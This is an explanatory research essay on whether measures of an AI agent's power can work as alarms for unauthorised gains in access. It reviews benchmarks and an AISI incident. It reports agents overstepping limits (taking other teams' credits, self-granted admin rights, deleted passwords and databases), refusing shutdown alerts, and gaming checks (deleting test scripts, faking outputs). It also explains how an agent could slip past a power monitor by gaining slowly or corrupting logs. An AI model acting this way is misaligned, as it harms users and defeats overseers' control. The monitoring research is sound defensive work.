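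A test should compare each unauthorised gain with two harmless runs, one in which the agent does the same task and gains nothing, and one in which it makes the same gain with permission. Without the second run, the test can show that a measure detects gains, but not that it separates unauthorised gains from permitted ones. The login study by Song and colleagues has this limitation because its tasks required the agent to log in.

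The evaluator should fix the measure, goals, horizon, boundary and baseline before seeing any labels. Otherwise, she could try combinations until one happened to separate the two groups. After fixing these choices, she can use half of the tasks to choose the alarm threshold and the other half to count missed gains and false alarms.

Fifty unauthorised gains are enough to estimate the alarm's detection rate roughly. If the alarm catches 45 of them, the true rate plausibly lies between 79% and 96%. Estimating the false alarm rate takes far more data, because a useful alarm must rarely go off in harmless runs. To be 95% sure that fewer than one harmless run in a thousand sets it off, a tester needs about 3,000 harmless runs without a false alarm.

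A plain list of newly gained permissions should also go through the same test. Making the list takes almost no effort, so empowerment or POWER is worth computing only if it does better.

### No such study exists yet

No published study appears to have tested empowerment or attainable utility against known cases of dangerous acquisition. The gridworld tests of AUP labelled harmful outcomes, but they tested whether a penalty changes what an agent does, not whether readings can separate harmful runs from harmless ones. Overman and Bayati tested their penalty on labelled choices in text games, but the penalty uses other models' ratings in place of attainable utilities. In *SafeMCP*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) define an agent's power as the set of tools it can use in a state and build runs that contain power-seeking, but they use those runs to develop a filter for risky tools.

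*Just Ask Jev* (2026) tests detectors of bad behaviour, not measures of control, but a validation of those measures would take the same form. One of its tests uses examples from MACHIAVELLI labelled for power-seeking. A detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random power-seeking example above a random example without power-seeking, so guessing scores 0.5. The best detectors in two groups scored 0.73 and 0.84, while the best scores on two of the deception tests were above 0.99.

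A detector that flagged every example would get an F1 score of 0.69 on this test (F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of cases caught). This implies about 53% of the examples were power-seeking, a far higher share than any company would expect among its own agents' runs.

### Benchmarks that label what agents do

Several benchmarks supply labelled runs. In *Instrumental Choices*, an agent works through seven office tasks in a terminal, each with an official route and a shortcut. For example, it can keep a service from slowing down by taking another team's credits, or submit a job on time by using an account with higher privileges. Each task has eight versions, and every model does each version three times, for 168 runs per model and 1,680 across the ten models. A program checks the final state of the environment to determine whether the agent took the shortcut.

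Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The counts for each version follow from the published differences between them:

| Version of the tasks | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden | 4 |
| Forbidden, with monitoring | 6 |
| Forbidden, critical stakes | 4 |
| Forbidden, critical stakes framed as existential | 3 |
| Forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |
| Policy vague | 14 |
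| Shortcut permitted | 17 |
| Permitted, but useless for the task | 1 |

Raising the stakes made no difference, but blocking the official route increased the rate by 15.7 percentage points. In most of the cases the researchers reviewed, the agent had tried the official route first.

Of the 86 cases, 54 are clear violations, which is about enough to estimate a rough detection rate. In another 18 the policy permitted the shortcut, and the remaining 14 are debatable because the policy was vague.

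The permitted runs provide the matched cases needed for validation. The agent moves the same credits to the same team in both versions, and only the policy differs, so empowerment calculated from account balances and server settings would be the same for both. A measure of control alone cannot distinguish an authorised gain from an unauthorised one, so the overseer also has to compare the gain with what the task allows.

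Two Gemini models account for 57 of the 86 cases, and three of the seven tasks account for 73. A measure could do well on this benchmark by detecting a few behaviors typical of those two models, so a validation should test it on models and tasks that were not used to set the threshold.

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven models as administrators of a sandboxed Linux machine. In one task, the model had to create a user who could only read the log files. A power-seeking model would also give itself permanent administrator rights. Each run consisted of ten tasks in a single conversation. The researchers varied whether the model faced termination for poor results and whether it was told in the prompt that its work would be reviewed for shortcuts. Each model completed ten runs under each of the four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks.

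A language model then judged each task for five kinds of behaviour:

- self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown;
- increased autonomy, such as unnecessary administrator rights;
- resource acquisition;
- unauthorised changes to the environment;
- concealment, such as tampering with logs.

The judge flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers agreed with 40. After correction, the rates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with every other model at or below 1.54%. As a positive control, Azarm and colleagues explicitly instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges and persist when told to stop, and the judge flagged all 40 of these runs.

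The positive control shows the judge catches blatant cases but is weak evidence about subtle ones. Azarm and colleagues read only a sample of the 2,749 tasks the judge had passed and assumed the rest were harmless too. They also tuned the judge to overlook unneeded administrator commands where these are common practice. An empowerment alarm might well go off for such commands, so validating the alarm on SysAdmin would require new labels for them.

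Models sought power in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of tasks they finished within five. A long run also gives an agent more chances to gain access for harmless reasons, so a measure could look accurate merely because it rises with the length of the run. The matched harmless runs should therefore be about as long as the harmful ones.

Coding agents provide more cases. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four coding products on 500 scenarios, in about 7,500 runs. The requests were harmless, and fixed rules flagged any action outside the scope of the request that changed something or read a sensitive file. Claude Code never exceeded the permitted scope when the prompt spelled it out, but did so in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed only that passage. A validation of the measures should include both versions of the prompt,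 because prompts that state the limits may produce too few violations to study.

Qu and colleagues also wrote scripts that imitate a cautious, a moderate and an overeager agent, and kept a scenario only if the overeager script broke more rules than the cautious one. A validation of the measures could use the same method, because a script's behaviour is known in advance. Results also depend on the software around a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded its scope in 1.1% of runs in one product and 27.7% in another, so a result from one product may not hold in another. *SNARE* (2026) extended this kind of test to 10,000 runs and found unauthorised actions in 19.51% of them.

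### Labels on words and story choices

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, followed one small language model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through training. They gave 76 prompts to each of 16 saved versions, and another model judged whether the answers contained reasoning such as how to evade shutdown or make copies of itself. The share of answers that did was 25.0% after the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, and 38.2% after a second stage before reinforcement learning. It peaked at 46.1% near step 200 of reinforcement learning and fell to 11.8% by the end. A second judge agreed with the first on 69% of answers on average, but only 55% at the peak, so the height of the peak is uncertain.

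Sixteen versions of one model with different rates would make a good test of whether a measure follows a change in behaviour, but researchers would first have to give each saved version a server to work on. The prompts elicit only text, so the model has no environment to control and there is no empowerment to measure.

MACHIAVELLI, which Pan and colleagues released in 2023, was an early attempt to label power directly, in text games. According to *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), each scene has a score for four kinds of power: physical energy, money, effects on others' well-being and social influence. An agent's power is the sum of these scores over a game, averaged over several games.

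The total depends on the units, because someone has to decide how much money equals how much social influence. The labels also record the influence a character uses, while empowerment measures the choices it has left. For example, a character who burns down the only bridge out of town uses a lot of energy but can then reach fewer places.

Unlike a server, a text game has a finite map of scenes and links, so researchers could calculate exact empowerment and POWER for every scene and compare the results with the labels. This would probably be the easiest validation to run, but it could not separate authorised from unauthorised gains because the games have no list of permissions.

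### What the measures would have registered in a real incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, discovered that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, this happened in 10 of 122 runs. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the usual safeguards. AISI has found no resulting harm and is not certain that the agents knew they were acting in the real world.

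Nobody has published readings for these runs, so the table is reasoning from the definitions and not a result.

| Measure | What it would probably have registered | What it would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Count of permissions | Wide reach before the first run | Which runs went wrong |
| Empowerment | High control from the start, if the state included the internet | The moment when an agent left its task |
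| Effective empowerment | Outside effects that later appeared in the agent's own record | Failed attempts, and effects after the recording ended |
| POWER with random goals | Little, if the goals concerned only the test network | Most of the incident |
| Power of the people affected | A loss, if the attempts had succeeded | Attempts that failed |

All 122 runs had internet access, so a measurement taken at the start could not have separated the 10 from the other 112. It could still have shown the testers how much every agent could reach. A list of harmful goals, such as "an outsider runs the agent's code", would also have helped with this. At a discount rate near 1, though, POWER over that goal would hardly have changed when the agent began to pursue it, because it already had a way to do so.

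Effective empowerment is the measure most likely to respond to what an agent does. However, influence over people was a large part of what went wrong, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out indirect influence over other people's beliefs and decisions.

The agents did make one clear gain when one of them left accounts and other material online that agents in later runs found and used. A measurement that treats each run as a separate agent would show no gain for the first agent and might count the accounts as part of the later agents' surroundings. Treating all the runs as one agent would have captured the gain.

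General network monitoring alerted AISI's security team to unusual data transfers. An alarm for one specific kind of traffic was enough to detect them, without any estimate of the agents' power.

### How many alarms would be real

Even an accurate alarm can be nearly useless if the events it is meant to detect are rare. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in detecting computer break-ins, because harmless events vastly outnumber intrusions.

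Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day, 5 of them dangerous. An alarm that catches 90% of dangerous runs and goes off in 2% of harmless ones would average 4.5 true alarms and about 200 false ones a day, so about 2% of its alarms would be true.

| Dangerous runs caught | Harmless runs that set it off | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
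| 90% | 2% | 4.5 | 200 | 2.2% |
| 100% | 2% | 5 | 200 | 2.4% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 4.5 | 10 | 31% |
| 60% | 0.1% | 3 | 10 | 23% |

Catching every dangerous run would barely raise the share of the first alarm's alerts that are correct, while cutting its false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to 31%. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the first alarm requires 34 hours of work a day and the third under two and a half. The last row shows how fewer false alarms might come with more missed runs. That alarm misses four dangerous runs in ten, so it lets through 2 a day instead of the first alarm's one every two days, but a much larger share of its alerts are correct.

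The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common dangerous runs are. In a test set where 53% of examples are positive, as in *Just Ask Jev*, the first alarm would be right 98% of the time. A validation should therefore report the two error rates and leave each company to calculate the share for its own agents.

The most promising way to reduce false alarms is to exclude gains that the task authorises. Subtracting the authorised number of bits from the agent's reading does this poorly, because it can hide an unauthorised gain of the same size. Suppose a task authorises the maintenance agent to open the administrator account on one server, a gain of 4 bits, but the agent opens the account on a different server, also a gain of 4 bits. The excess is zero. The overseer should instead compare the operations and resources the agent gained with those the task authorised, and use the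 measure to rank any that were not authorised. The account on the wrong server would then be listed with a gain of 4 bits.

It is unknown whether this would reach 0.1%. The lists would have to be nearly complete, because harmless agents often need something nobody expected, and each such case sets off the alarm.

### Harm without a rise, and rises without harm

An agent can do great damage with the access it already has. In one scenario from Qu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, and another is the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four products they tested deleted the passwords. Deleting them doesn't increase what the agent can do, and may reduce it, because the agent can no longer use the passwords either. Qu and colleagues also cite a real agent that destroyed more than 1,200 records and another that erased a company's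 production database and its backup.

An alarm that responds only to rises in the agent's power would miss all of these cases. A measure of any change in attainable utility, like the AUP penalty, could register the deletion if one of its goals required the live system. A measure of the users' power could also register it, because they can no longer log in.

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) includes harms that require no new access, such as cancelling the dispatch of an emergency service. The agent could already cancel dispatches, so its empowerment did not rise beforehand. If the state description leaves out the person waiting for help, even a measure of other people's power would not detect the harm.

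Refusing to stop is a borderline case. SysAdmin included a security alert with the correct code that told the model to abandon its task. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of the alerts, calling them attempts at manipulation. Azarm and colleagues did not count these refusals as power-seeking. A model that keeps working has the same measured power as it had a minute earlier, but more than it would have had if it had obeyed, so a measure would register the refusal only if it compared the model's power with what it would have had after obeying.

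An agent's actions can also increase the power of others. In one case from Anthropic's internal log of its agents doing more than the user intended, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to a computing cluster. The agent already had the token, so its own access probably didn't change, but anyone who could read that part of the cluster gained access to the engineer's account. To notice the change, an overseer would have to track who can use each credential.

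Harmless rises are probably much more common. A new tool, a software update that adds commands, or a task that requires an administrator account for an hour can raise the reading in thousands of runs on the same day. If the company knows the cause, it can take new readings for every agent and use them as the baseline. But it should first check what each agent has gained, since a dangerous acquisition on the same day would otherwise become part of the new baseline.

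### When the agent can affect the reading

A measure that works on agents unaware of it may fail once their scores affect them. Song and colleagues warn that agents trained to raise their empowerment may game the metric and explore unsafely. An estimate based on recorded behaviour is easy to game, because an agent can raise its effective empowerment just by making pointless random choices.

An agent can also easily keep its reading low deliberately. It can act the same way in every run, which keeps its effective empowerment at zero, or it can gain power slowly. If the alarm goes off at a rise of 1 bit per run, an agent that gains half a bit in each of eight runs ends up 4 bits higher without setting it off. Comparing each reading with the one from the agent's first day, as well as with the previous one, would catch the slow gain.

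The agent may also be able to change the data. Models in SysAdmin got around the tests that checked their work. After struggling for 15 turns to configure a server, GPT-5.2 deleted the test script. GPT-5 Mini could not build a database program, so it read the test file and wrote a fake program that gave the expected answers. Neither model was trying to hide a gain in power, but an agent that will tamper with a test to pass a task might also tamper with a log that could get it switched off.

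The logs, the estimator and the list of authorised access should therefore sit on a machine that the agent can't write to. The agent could still influence what gets recorded. If it writes its own scripts and every script prints "done" whatever it did, an estimator that reads only this text would estimate that the agent's actions have almost no effect. The overseer should instead record the accounts, files and network connections directly from the server.

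Training against a measure makes it less useful for monitoring. If developers penalise the agent whenever the measure rises, a low reading afterwards could mean that the agent has stopped acquiring power, or that it now acquires power in ways the measure doesn't cover, such as through a helper program. Developers who train against one measure should reserve a different one for monitoring, and the plain list of new permissions is a good candidate.
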